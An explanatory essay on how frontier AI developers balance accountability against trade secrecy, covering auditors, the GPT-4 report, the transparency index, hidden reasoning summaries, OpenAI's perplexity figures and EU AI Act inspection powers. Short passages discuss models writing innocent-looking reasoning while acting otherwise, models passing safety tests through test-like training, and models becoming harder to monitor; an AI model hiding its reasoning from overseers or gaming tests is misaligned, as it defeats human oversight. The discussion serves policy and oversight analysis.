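# Accountability and secrecy: inspecting a leading AI developer without giving away its methods

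## What a leading AI developer must show, to whom, and what it wants to hide

A leading AI developer is the company or state project whose AI systems are the most capable at a given time. People use these systems to write software, get medical advice and sometimes break into other people's computers, so governments, customers and citizens want to know how the developer builds and guards them. The developer wants to keep some of this secret because part of its lead is knowledge that its rivals lack, but an inspector would often have to see that knowledge to do the job properly.

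Accountability here means that outsiders can find out what the developer did, judge it against a rule or a promise, and make the developer answer for the result. In practice, a developer decides separately whether to disclose each fact to each recipient, though arguments about accountability and secrecy often treat it as either open or closed. A few of these decisions cause most of the difficulty.

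### Models, weights and method secrets

An AI system is built around a model, a very large calculation that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output, such as the next word of an answer. The calculation uses billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, computers run the model on an enormous number of examples, measure how far each output is from the desired one, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. Anyone who has the trained weights and enough suitable chips can run the model.

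Method secrets are the developer's unpublished knowledge of how to produce good weights. They include the architecture (the layout of the calculation), training procedures, data recipes and research findings, such as which promising ideas failed.

A leaked method can do more damage than its size suggests. Suppose, hypothetically, that the leading developer discovers a procedure that reaches a given level of skill with a quarter of the usual computation, and its training run takes three months. A rival with the same chips and the older procedure needs twelve. If an employee changes jobs and describes the procedure, without copying any files, the rival's next run also takes three months, and the leader loses nine months of its lead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of open research questions, warns that such secrets let others train powerful models with fewer resources,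 and says that protecting them is likely more neglected than protecting model weights.

Secrecy probably delays rivals without stopping them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how weaker systems catch up with the strongest, on the simplifying assumption that better methods reach every developer. If a leading company keeps its improvements to itself, rivals could catch up much more slowly, but in the long run they still catch up as long as the field shares some progress.

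### Four audiences

Regulators need facts that show whether a rule applies and whether the developer followed it, such as whether the law covers the model, whether the developer ran the tests it promised, and whether it reported an accident in time. They also need evidence strong enough to defend a penalty in court. They seldom need to know how to build the model.

Auditors need the most access because they check safety claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors interview staff and see model internals, training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power. They argue that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. The developer's board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full audit report. Everyone else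 would get a summary or a redacted version. Such an auditor is a trusted intermediary, a third party that sees confidential information and passes on only its conclusions.

An allied government that lets its hospitals or army depend on a model built abroad will suffer from that model's faults, so it wants to know what the model can do, how well the developer guards it and what has already gone wrong. Insurers, investors and business customers are in a similar position. According to Brundage and colleagues, some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether because the risks are new, potentially catastrophic and poorly described. An insurer wants comparable figures on failures and doesn't need to see the model's architecture. Sharing information with an allied government is more awkward, because a security partner may also be home to a competing developer.

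The public decides whether to accept a developer's power as legitimate. To have grounds for accepting that power or objecting to it, people who never chose the developer need to know what its systems can do, what harm they have caused, what the developer is aiming for, and who inside it makes the decisions. Few of them could learn much from its training code. But rivals can also read anything the developer publishes for the public.

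### Which facts are worth what

The ratings below are rough judgements. A different inspector, or a different rival, would move some of them by a step.

| Kind of fact | Value for accountability | Value to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | High: they show what the system can do and where it fails | Low to medium: they reveal the size of the lead but not its cause |
| Incidents | High: they show which protections failed in use | Low: they mostly embarrass the developer |
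| Safeguards | High: auditors compare them with the developer's promises | Low to medium: attackers gain more from the details than rivals do |
| Computing power used | Medium: legal duties can depend on it | Medium: set beside test results, it shows how efficient the methods are |
| Data sources | High: they bear on copyright, privacy and bias | High: a rival can look for the same sources |
| Architecture | Medium: some safety claims depend on it | High: a rival can reuse the design |
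| Training procedure | High: it helps to show whether a model is safe or merely good at passing tests | High: it is the recipe for the next model |
| Weights | High: with access to them, an auditor can run its own tests and look inside the model | Very high: they are the finished product |

Inspectors have strong reasons to examine a developer's data sources, training procedure and weights, but the developer also has strong reasons to keep them secret. The conflict over architecture is nearly as strong. A developer has little competitive reason to withhold test results or information about incidents, so a refusal to disclose them is more likely to be about liability or embarrassment.

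When a model refuses every dangerous request in a safety test, training may have given it a reliable habit of refusing, or the developer may have trained it on questions very like the ones in the test. The answers look identical in both cases, so an auditor would need records of the training procedure to tell them apart. A rival could also learn a lot from those records. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper on outside testing, mentions one engineering advance with a claimed speedup of 7.6 times as an example of what an owner would rather keep from competitors. It adds that a company with access to non-public data would lose an advantage by sharing the datasets it made from that data.

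Papers disagree about how much stolen model weights are worth to a thief. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding models in chip memory, argues that a competitor could serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage and that the thief could also remove the model's safeguards. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes, however, that a thief saves only the cost of training. Every answer still requires computing power, and if developers come to rely on long computation when the model answers, a thief operating at commercial scale would pay far more for that computation than the training had cost. This expense matters much less to a state or criminal group that needs the model for only a handful of operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly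 documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there is no well-documented case to settle the question.

The problem in the weights row is easier to solve than it looks, because an auditor needs to use the weights but doesn't need a copy. The auditor can work on the developer's premises, or the test can run inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read.

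### Telling and proving

Disclosure means telling someone a fact about a system, while verification means giving that person grounds to believe it without having to trust whoever makes the claim. Suppose a law puts extra duties on the developer of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and a developer reports a figure just under the limit. The developer has disclosed the figure, but to verify it, someone has to compare it with the number of chips, the hours they ran and the electricity they drew.

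A rival would learn little from the figure alone, but could learn from the logs behind it how the developer spread the work across its chips, how many trial runs it abandoned and how long it spent on each stage. Proving a fact can therefore give away methods that stating it would not, so the table understates the conflict wherever the recipient has reason to doubt the developer's word.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a four-level scale by how much the auditors must trust the company. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information the company gives them, while at the highest they could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible, so an audit today can catch honest mistakes more easily than deliberate deception.

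### Bostrom's kinds of openness

In 2017, when Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu still regularly presented their latest AI research at conferences, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether such openness was good for the world. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he treats openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices and reaches different conclusions about them.

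He expects the open sharing of science and source code to do good for some time, because it spreads useful technology quickly and cheaply. But he worries about the final period before superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, and the race becomes close. Suppose the leader finishes such a system and needs another six months to make it controllable. It can stop to do this if it is a year ahead, but if it is only a month ahead, some less careful competitor will overtake it. Similarly, only a developer with a large enough lead can accept a safety measure that makes its system run a hundred times slower.

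A project could publish its work now and stop when the stakes rise. But according to Bostrom, one of the main attractions of openness is the hope that it will keep a small group from monopolising advanced AI, and a policy that the developer can reverse at will is not a credible promise to share.

He is more favorable to other kinds of openness. Openness about safety techniques seems to him unambiguously good, provided it does not reveal too much else. He generally welcomes openness about goals and governance, since competitors who expect to gain from the leader's success have less reason to cut corners. He considers openness about capabilities mixed, because it helps societies prepare and shows governments when to step in but may also spur rivals on. He lists data but gives no separate verdict on it. Perhaps his most useful observation is that, to plan better, society needs to know a project's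 plans and capabilities but not its technical details. Regulators and the public can therefore get much of what they need without learning the developer's secret methods.

His case for closed methods is theoretical, and he calls his conclusions tentative. It also assumes that the developer will use its lead responsibly. A lead makes a pause possible, but a developer can just as well use it to go faster or gather power, and outsiders who cannot inspect the developer will not know which it has chosen.

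### Whose interest a secret serves

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) whose work it cannot observe and whose interests differ from its own. A patient depends on a surgeon in this way, and the public arguably depends on an AI developer in the same way. Disclosure exposes the developer to lawsuits, criticism and competition, while most of the benefit goes to other people. The developer will therefore tend to overstate the harm of disclosure, even when it believes what it says. Trade-secret protection is meant to let inventors recoup their investment before others copy them, not to hide poor work.

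Legal scholarship from 2026 turns this suspicion into a test for automated decision systems, such as those that sort job applicants. The maker must first publish an error profile showing how often the system wrongly favours people, how often it wrongly rejects them, and how both rates differ between groups. It fails the test if it cannot produce one. The breakdown by group matters because a system with 10 per cent errors overall may be right 97 per cent of the time for one group and 65 per cent for another. Publishing these figures does not reveal the maker's methods. If the figures are good for every group, the maker's claim to secrecy deserves some weight, but if they are bad or uneven, the burden shifts to the maker to either justify them or disclose more, in stages.

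The test fits a hiring tool better than it fits a leading developer's model, which does thousands of different things and has no single table of right and wrong answers. The paper that proposes it suggests comparable measures for systems that generate text or act on their own, though these are harder to define precisely. A leading developer's secret methods are also closer to what trade-secret law is meant to protect, since they cost a great deal to discover and competitors would certainly use them. The test has the most force in the upper rows of the table, where a claim of commercial harm is weakest.

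Showing everything to everyone can also do harm. *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires*, a June 2026 essay by the data scientist Eli Talbert in The Regulatory Review, distinguishes audit transparency, which opens a system to regulators, from operational transparency, which reveals its decision rules to the people it judges and to the market. Once borrowers understood credit scoring, an industry grew up to raise scores without making anyone more creditworthy. Talbert thinks wide disclosure is risky when people have strong reasons to game a system, they have the skill to do it, and the system measures something other than what it is supposed to achieve. People then work to satisfy the published rule instead of serving the regulator's purpose. He would give detailed access to regulators, auditors and qualified researchers, much as the US Census Bureau lets researchers work on restricted data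 in secure rooms.

The essay offers examples but no measurements, and it covers gaming by applicants and websites, not copying by rivals. Its point still applies to AI safeguards, because a published list of what a filter blocks helps anyone who wants to get past it. Talbert concedes that people find it harder to contest a decision when they cannot see how a system reached it. He answers the objection that regulators may fail to act by saying that the remedy is stronger audit powers, compulsory reporting of bad outcomes and better rights to challenge decisions.

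Both positions allow disclosure to a restricted audience. The legal test treats the public as the normal audience and makes an exception for auditors, agencies or courts when publication would do real harm, whereas The Regulatory Review essay starts from the restricted audience whenever gaming is likely. A restricted audience is hard to avoid for data recipes, training procedures and weights. But an intermediary is an agent too. An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to please it, an agency may lack the expertise to interpret what it receives, and citizens who see only the conclusion cannot easily tell a careful inspection from a lax one. Their ability to judge the inspection depends on how much of the evidence the intermediary may publish, which outside evaluators and AI companies were disputing in 2026.

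## The GPT-4 report and what developers stopped publishing

In March 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stopped publishing the methods behind its flagship models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) details what the new model could do. GPT-4 scored around the top 10 per cent of candidates on a simulated bar exam, for example, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10 per cent. The report covers how OpenAI built the model in one short paragraph. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the design that nearly all language models share. OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), then adjusted it using human feedback. The company withheld the model's size and the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the amount of computation, the make-up of the dataset and the training method. The report devotes half a sentence to the reasons,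 which were competition and safety.

OpenAI used to disclose more about how it built its models. Its 2020 GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the number of weights (175 billion) and layers, the sources of the training text and the share of each, and the total computation. OpenAI kept the weights and sold access to the model, but a well-funded reader could try to build something similar, and Meta did so in 2022. With GPT-4, OpenAI began to withhold the method as well as the weights.

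Critics objected most to OpenAI's silence about its training data. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, which makes tools for exploring datasets, argued that the choice of training data builds biases into a model, and that people need to know about those biases to decide where not to use it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision in an interview with The Verge and said the company's earlier openness had been a mistake. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to produce, and that many companies wanted to do the same. He added that safety was not yet as strong a reason for secrecy as competition, but would become one as models grew more capable of harm.

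The two reasons for withholding details, competition and safety, call for different policies. A commercial secret loses its value once rivals catch up, so a company can publish it later, but a method that helps people build something dangerous may stay dangerous. OpenAI didn't say which details it withheld for which reason. It promised further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing both concerns against the scientific value of openness, but it didn't name the parties or set a date.

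Developers want to know how well a large model will perform before they train it, and the GPT-4 report includes an unusual test of whether OpenAI could predict this. OpenAI took models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation and measured their loss, a number that falls as predictions improve, on internal code it had kept out of the training data. It then fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the computation and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. But OpenAI scaled the horizontal axis so that GPT-4's computation equals 1 and did not state the fitted constants. The report therefore showed that OpenAI could forecast its models' performance without revealing how much computation it had used to train any of them.

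### Scoring transparency

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure how much developers disclose. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced a score out of 100 for the makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. A company gets one point for each of 100 questions, called indicators, that it answers adequately. The questions cover the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compare the three editions so far in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

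| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers, from public sources |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies, in reports they submitted |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | The companies, except for six on which the researchers gathered it |

The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), presents the December 2025 edition as the current one.

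The averages are a poor guide to the trend. Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new procedure, which led companies to reveal facts they had never published, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators, made several of them stricter and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14, so some of the fall would have happened even if no company had become more secretive.

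Other evidence suggests that some companies did disclose less. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. A harder test doesn't easily explain why the two leaders fell to the bottom, since it would lower everyone's score. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score was high.

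In 2025, companies disclosed least about training data, training computation, how people use their models, and how the models affect the economy. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. OpenAI had been fairly open about this in 2023. It searched for exam questions in GPT-4's training data, reported the lower of the scores with and without them, and admitted that it had trained the model on part of a mathematics benchmark. Customers need this information to interpret the scores, and disclosing it gives rivals little help.

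### One company's answers

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows how the scoring works for o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. The first indicator covers how the developer acquired its data and lists six possible methods, including crawling the web, licensing data, using data from the company's own products and generating data with other models. OpenAI answered that it used information publicly available on the internet, information from third parties, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. The researchers gave the answer 0 because the exact methods remained unclear. "Publicly available", for example, could mean that OpenAI crawled websites or that it downloaded datasets others had assembled. OpenAI also did not specify whether it used text written by other models.

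A sample answer that would have earned the point is hardly longer. In it, an imaginary developer says that it crawls the internet, licenses data from third parties and generates data with models, but uses neither newly commissioned human data nor data from its other products. A rival could not reconstruct a dataset from that, but an answer this definite might interest a copyright owner's lawyer, or a user who had not realised that the company trains on conversations.

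OpenAI earned a point for only one of the first 29 indicators, which cover data, computing power and environmental costs. It earned that point by naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can keep it out. Many of the other indicators require very little disclosure. For example, a company can give its training computation to one significant figure, and it earns the point on the pay and working conditions of the people who produce data even if it only admits that it doesn't know.

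Answers to some harmless-looking questions can reveal secrets about methods. In the sample answer on electricity, the imaginary developer divides the number of training operations by a standard number of operations per megawatt-hour. Anyone with the electricity figure can multiply it by the same standard number to recover the number of operations, so a developer that wants to hide its computation has a reason to hide its energy use and carbon emissions too. This is a small case of output leakage, in which a permitted answer lets the recipient infer a secret. Such leakage doesn't explain why developers also don't publish what data workers are paid.

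The researchers award a point for a clear statement without auditing the company to see whether it is true, so the index measures only disclosure. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where companies score poorly, which is one argument for legal duties to publish.

### Why users see a summary of the reasoning

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out its reasoning, often at length, before it answers. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. The written reasoning, called the chain of thought, gave OpenAI something new to withhold. The company shows users only a summary written by a model.

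Developers have a commercial motive to hide a model's reasoning, because a bare answer or a short summary gives a rival much less to train on. If the reasoning were visible, a rival could send the model a hundred thousand hard problems, collect the reasoning along with the answers, and train its own model to produce similar text. This is called distillation, and it copies much of the skill without the training procedure that created it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how well it works by teaching smaller models to reason with about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written with the help of its own model R1.

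When OpenAI announced o1, it cited competitive advantage, user experience and safety as reasons for hiding the model's chain of thought from users. Overseers can read the chain of thought to see whether a model is planning to deceive someone. But if the developer trains the model to keep that text polite and within the rules, the model may learn to write innocent reasoning regardless of what it does next. OpenAI therefore did not want to train the chain of thought to be presentable, and it did not want users to see it without that training.

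That argument is sound, but it supports hiding the text only from ordinary users. An auditor who can keep a secret would be the right person to read it. Users cannot tell what a summary leaves out, and a researcher who wants to know whether a model cheated on a test has to ask the company. The practice has continued. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, a news article about GPT-5.2, lists reasoning summaries among that model's features and lists its size, architecture, training data and methods as "undisclosed".

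### The perplexity figures of November 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published figures on base models, which have been through pretraining (the long first stage of learning to predict text) but not the later stages that make them useful assistants. Developers usually treat such figures as closely guarded trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. In the accompanying essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the figures show competitors more clearly where the company stands, but he considers shared safety measures urgent enough to outweigh that.

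The measure is log-perplexity, the same loss that OpenAI plotted for GPT-4 in 2023. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. At each position in a text, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then averages the results. A lower score is better. OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. These scores mean that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47.

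*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches some concrete milestone. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he didn't propose a first limit or a date. Still, these measurements come close to what Bostrom recommended, which was information about capabilities without technical details.

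Perplexity is a weak substitute for a published method because it misses everything after pretraining. Mint's *Explained* reproduces Pachocki's own list of drawbacks, including that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite being released almost three years apart. A regulator who watched only perplexity would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, probably the most important advance of those years.

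Perplexity can mislead even as a measure of prediction. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Confidence in correct predictions lowers perplexity, so a model that is right slightly more often but is less confident can score worse than a more confident one.

Comparing models from different companies is even harder, because the companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 80 on the same piece of code. If one company splits the code into 100 tokens and the other into 80, the models' losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Microsoft avoided this problem when it reported 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base, because it uses OpenAI's token system and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Other developers would need a common test and a unit such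 as loss per byte. OpenAI's own series may have a similar problem, because the company changed its token system with GPT-4o and the published curve may not correct for the change.

The number also doesn't show what caused the improvement, which people dispute. The cause matters because if AI systems are now making the discoveries that improve AI systems, progress may go on accelerating. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. A pseudonymous commentator, gw (2026), reaches a similar view in *gw's Shortform* from public remarks and release dates. gw suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used the computing power it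 had accumulated. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this. Testing it would require knowing how much computation each model used and which changes helped, information OpenAI has withheld since 2023. Raschka, too, wishes that the chart showed training computation.

Outsiders also can't check the figures, because the test consists of OpenAI's private code. Microsoft's result confirms that the test exists and that another company can use it, but doesn't confirm OpenAI's scores. Evaluators with access to internal records could confirm them.

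So the measurement can show how fast pretraining is improving without a description of the method. Someone who wants to know why it is improving, or whether a model is safe, still needs that description. Publishing the measurement also gives away some information, because rivals who had concluded that pretraining was exhausted learn that it isn't, and may move money and staff back to it.

Mowshowitz also quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who says that Anthropic should release its numbers because OpenAI's decision to publish its own shows that such numbers cannot be very commercially sensitive. His argument has some force, because each disclosure makes the next refusal harder to justify. But publishing does less harm to a company with impressive figures than to one whose figures reveal a weakness.

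### How long a secret method lasts

The best-known case is o1, which OpenAI announced on 12 September 2024 with only a general explanation of how it had trained the model. A little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 in mathematics and coding by DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper on the training method. Four months is only a rough measure of OpenAI's advantage, which lasted longer because OpenAI must have had the method for some time before the announcement. OpenAI also told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, in which case DeepSeek didn't start from nothing.

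Other rivals may have needed much longer. In a later entry on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic, nostalgebraist suggests, took about a year longer to get the same benefit from reinforcement learning at scale. This is a conjecture from sparse capability scores, and others explain Anthropic's acceleration differently.

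Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Most of the leading Chinese models have downloadable weights, so the figure also roughly indicates how far open models lag. The secrecy of methods accounts for only part of the seven months, because a developer can know a method for months before it has enough chips to use it.

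Suppose a developer discovers a method in January and its closest rival would find the same method in May. The developer loses four months of exclusive use if it publishes in January and two months if it publishes in March. If it waits until July, it loses none, because the rival has already had the method for two months. In general, the exclusive use lost is the time rivals would need to find the method minus the publication delay, and never less than zero.

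Nobody knows how long rivals will need. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of three months and a 20 per cent chance of eight. The average is still four. Publication after six months now shortens the developer's lead by two months in one case out of five, or by 0.4 months (about twelve days) on average. In return, outside researchers can look for flaws in the method and work out which earlier safety results depended on it. A rival that would have needed a year gains six months, but it is further behind anyway.

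This reasoning can fail if a lead compounds. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI systems doing AI research probably account for most of the increase. Suppose only the leader has such systems and does research at double speed, while a rival starts four months behind and works at the ordinary speed. By month 6 the leader has done twelve months' worth of ordinary research, which the rival doesn't match until month 16. If the leader finds a method in month 6 and publishes it six months later, the rival gets it four months sooner than it would have otherwise. If the leader finds a method in month 12, the same delay lets the rival get it ten months sooner. Because a fixed delay helps the rival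 more with each discovery, the developer will want to lengthen it or stop publishing.

If every developer has equally good AI researchers, the effect reverses and the leading developer can publish sooner, because rivals working at double speed find in two months what used to take them four. The case for longer secrecy therefore depends on whether the leader keeps its best systems to itself and whether automation caused the acceleration, which gw and nostalgebraist doubt.

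The calculation also leaves out people who would never have found the method on their own. If the method makes a dangerous model much cheaper to build, a six-month delay in publishing it only postpones the harm by six months, after which all of them have it. This concern is the safety half of OpenAI's 2023 justification, and it still applies after competitors catch up.

Even when delaying publication does little harm overall, it suits some readers better than others. Historians and rival scientists can wait six months, but a hospital choosing a model, or a regulator deciding whether its release was lawful, needs the facts while people are using the model. By the time the paper appears, the developer may have replaced that model with another whose methods are not yet published.

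## Disclosure laws in the EU and California, and xAI's trade-secret lawsuit

Laws in the European Union and California now require developers to disclose some of what they had stopped publishing. Under the EU's AI Act, developers give the most sensitive facts to a regulator that must keep them confidential. California mostly requires developers to publish documents on their own websites. One of its laws lets them black out trade secrets, but another, on training data, has no such exception. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued to stop the training-data law, so American judges have to decide whether a state may make a company publish facts that the company considers valuable because rivals don't know them.

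### Who learns what under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules for "general-purpose" models roughly cover foundation models. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four duties. A developer must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and national authorities. It must also give a shorter set of facts to firms that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* reproduces the original list of what the documentation for regulators must include, and the Commission's *Annex XII* page has the list for firms building on the model.

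| Fact | AI Office, on request | Firms building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, permitted uses, release date, licence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Architecture and number of weights | Yes | Yes, subject to trade-secret protection | No |
| Training methods, main design choices and the reasons for them | Yes | No | No |
| Training data | Type, origin, amount, selection, cleaning, checks for bias | Type, origin, cleaning methods | Summary of the content |
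| Computation and training time | Yes | No | No |
| Energy use | Yes, known or estimated | No | No |
| Test results | Yes, in more detail for the most advanced models | Enough to understand what the model can and cannot do | No |
| Deliberate attacks on the model as a test, and later adjustments | Yes, for the most advanced models | No | No |

The AI Office can therefore ask for nearly everything that the GPT-4 report left out. The middle column is more surprising, because it includes the architecture among the things a developer must tell its customers, and any rival can become a customer. Article 53 softens this requirement by letting the developer protect its trade secrets when it informs customers.

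A voluntary Code of Practice turns these lists into a form. Oliver and Bommasani (2025) led the transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, and Bommasani also works on the transparency index. According to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm AKD, the form covers general information, the model's properties, distribution and licences, use, the training process, data, computation and energy. Crosses beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or firms building on the model. Some items come in two versions. For example, the AI Office can get the number of weights to two significant figures, while a firm building on the model gets only a range.

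Those firms receive their information automatically, but regulators have to request theirs through the AI Office, and the *Model Documentation Form* says that each request will state its legal basis and purpose. So the developer ordinarily writes down its training recipe but keeps the document. This limits what a thief could steal from regulators in Brussels, but it also means that regulators have to suspect a problem before they read the documentation that would reveal it.

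The public gets the least information, though the summary of training content is more specific than the answers many companies give voluntarily. The AI Office's template requires a developer to name the large public datasets it used and the top 10 per cent of web domains it collected from, by amount of content taken. It requires much less detail about licensed data, where a list of suppliers would help rivals more.

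Developers that release a model's weights under a free and open licence, and publish information on its architecture and use, don't have to prepare the first two sets of documents unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. A company can therefore release its model to everyone without having to document its training methods for the regulator.

### The duty of confidentiality and the power to inspect

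Everyone who applies the AI Act, from officials to outside experts, has to protect trade secrets and source code. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* gives the rule as it stood before the amendments of July 2026. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must guard it against hackers, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if they have agreed to protect it adequately. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) connects this arrangement with the EU's principles of transparency and proportionality, with access narrowing as information becomes more sensitive.

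A regulator that reads secret documents still has to check whether they are true. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The developer must answer, and it risks a fine if the answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate large-scale risks from the most advanced models.

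*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out how such an evaluation works. The European Commission can require access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging as far as the evaluation requires. A developer that recorded the regulator's questions could train its next model to pass the test. But with logging off, investigators would find it harder to establish later who had copied a file.

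The regulation guards against that risk with rules about outside experts. Before appointing one, the Commission must check the expert's security procedures and look for any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to the choice, and the Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to protect business secrets.

The Commission must sometimes protect one company's secrets from another company it is accusing. Suppose it wants to fine a developer and its file includes a competitor's training records. The accused company has a right to defend itself, but its engineers shouldn't learn the competitor's methods. Under the regulation, the company receives redacted copies of the documents mentioned in the accusation, and only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the full file, if necessary on the Commission's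 premises. They may not tell their client what they read. If one of them takes a job with the client or another company in the same market within three years of the investigation, they must inform the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents. These limits weaken the defence, because the company's own engineers, who may be best placed to spot a technical mistake, cannot see all of the evidence.

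### The first requests

Until August 2026 the Commission depended on developers' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by that spring OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, had not led to access. When a journalist asked how the Commission would keep such a model safe, its spokesperson gave no specifics.

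The powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Later that month the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, though they reportedly include makers of some of the most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had still not published a detailed summary of their training content a year after that duty began, and had taken no part in informal talks with the AI Office. For a company worried about rivals, this public summary is the least demanding disclosure in the table.

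Lawyers give different accounts of the requests. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says they went out on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". That title matters because, for some AI systems, the Act lets a company ignore a "simple" request. Article 91 makes no such distinction for the makers of general-purpose models. Under Article 91, they must supply what the Commission requests, so on that reading the recipients had to answer. Mondaq puts the maximum fine for ignoring a request at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

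In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission asked how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Answering these questions would not expose a training recipe. The same newsletter describes an open letter from civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results.

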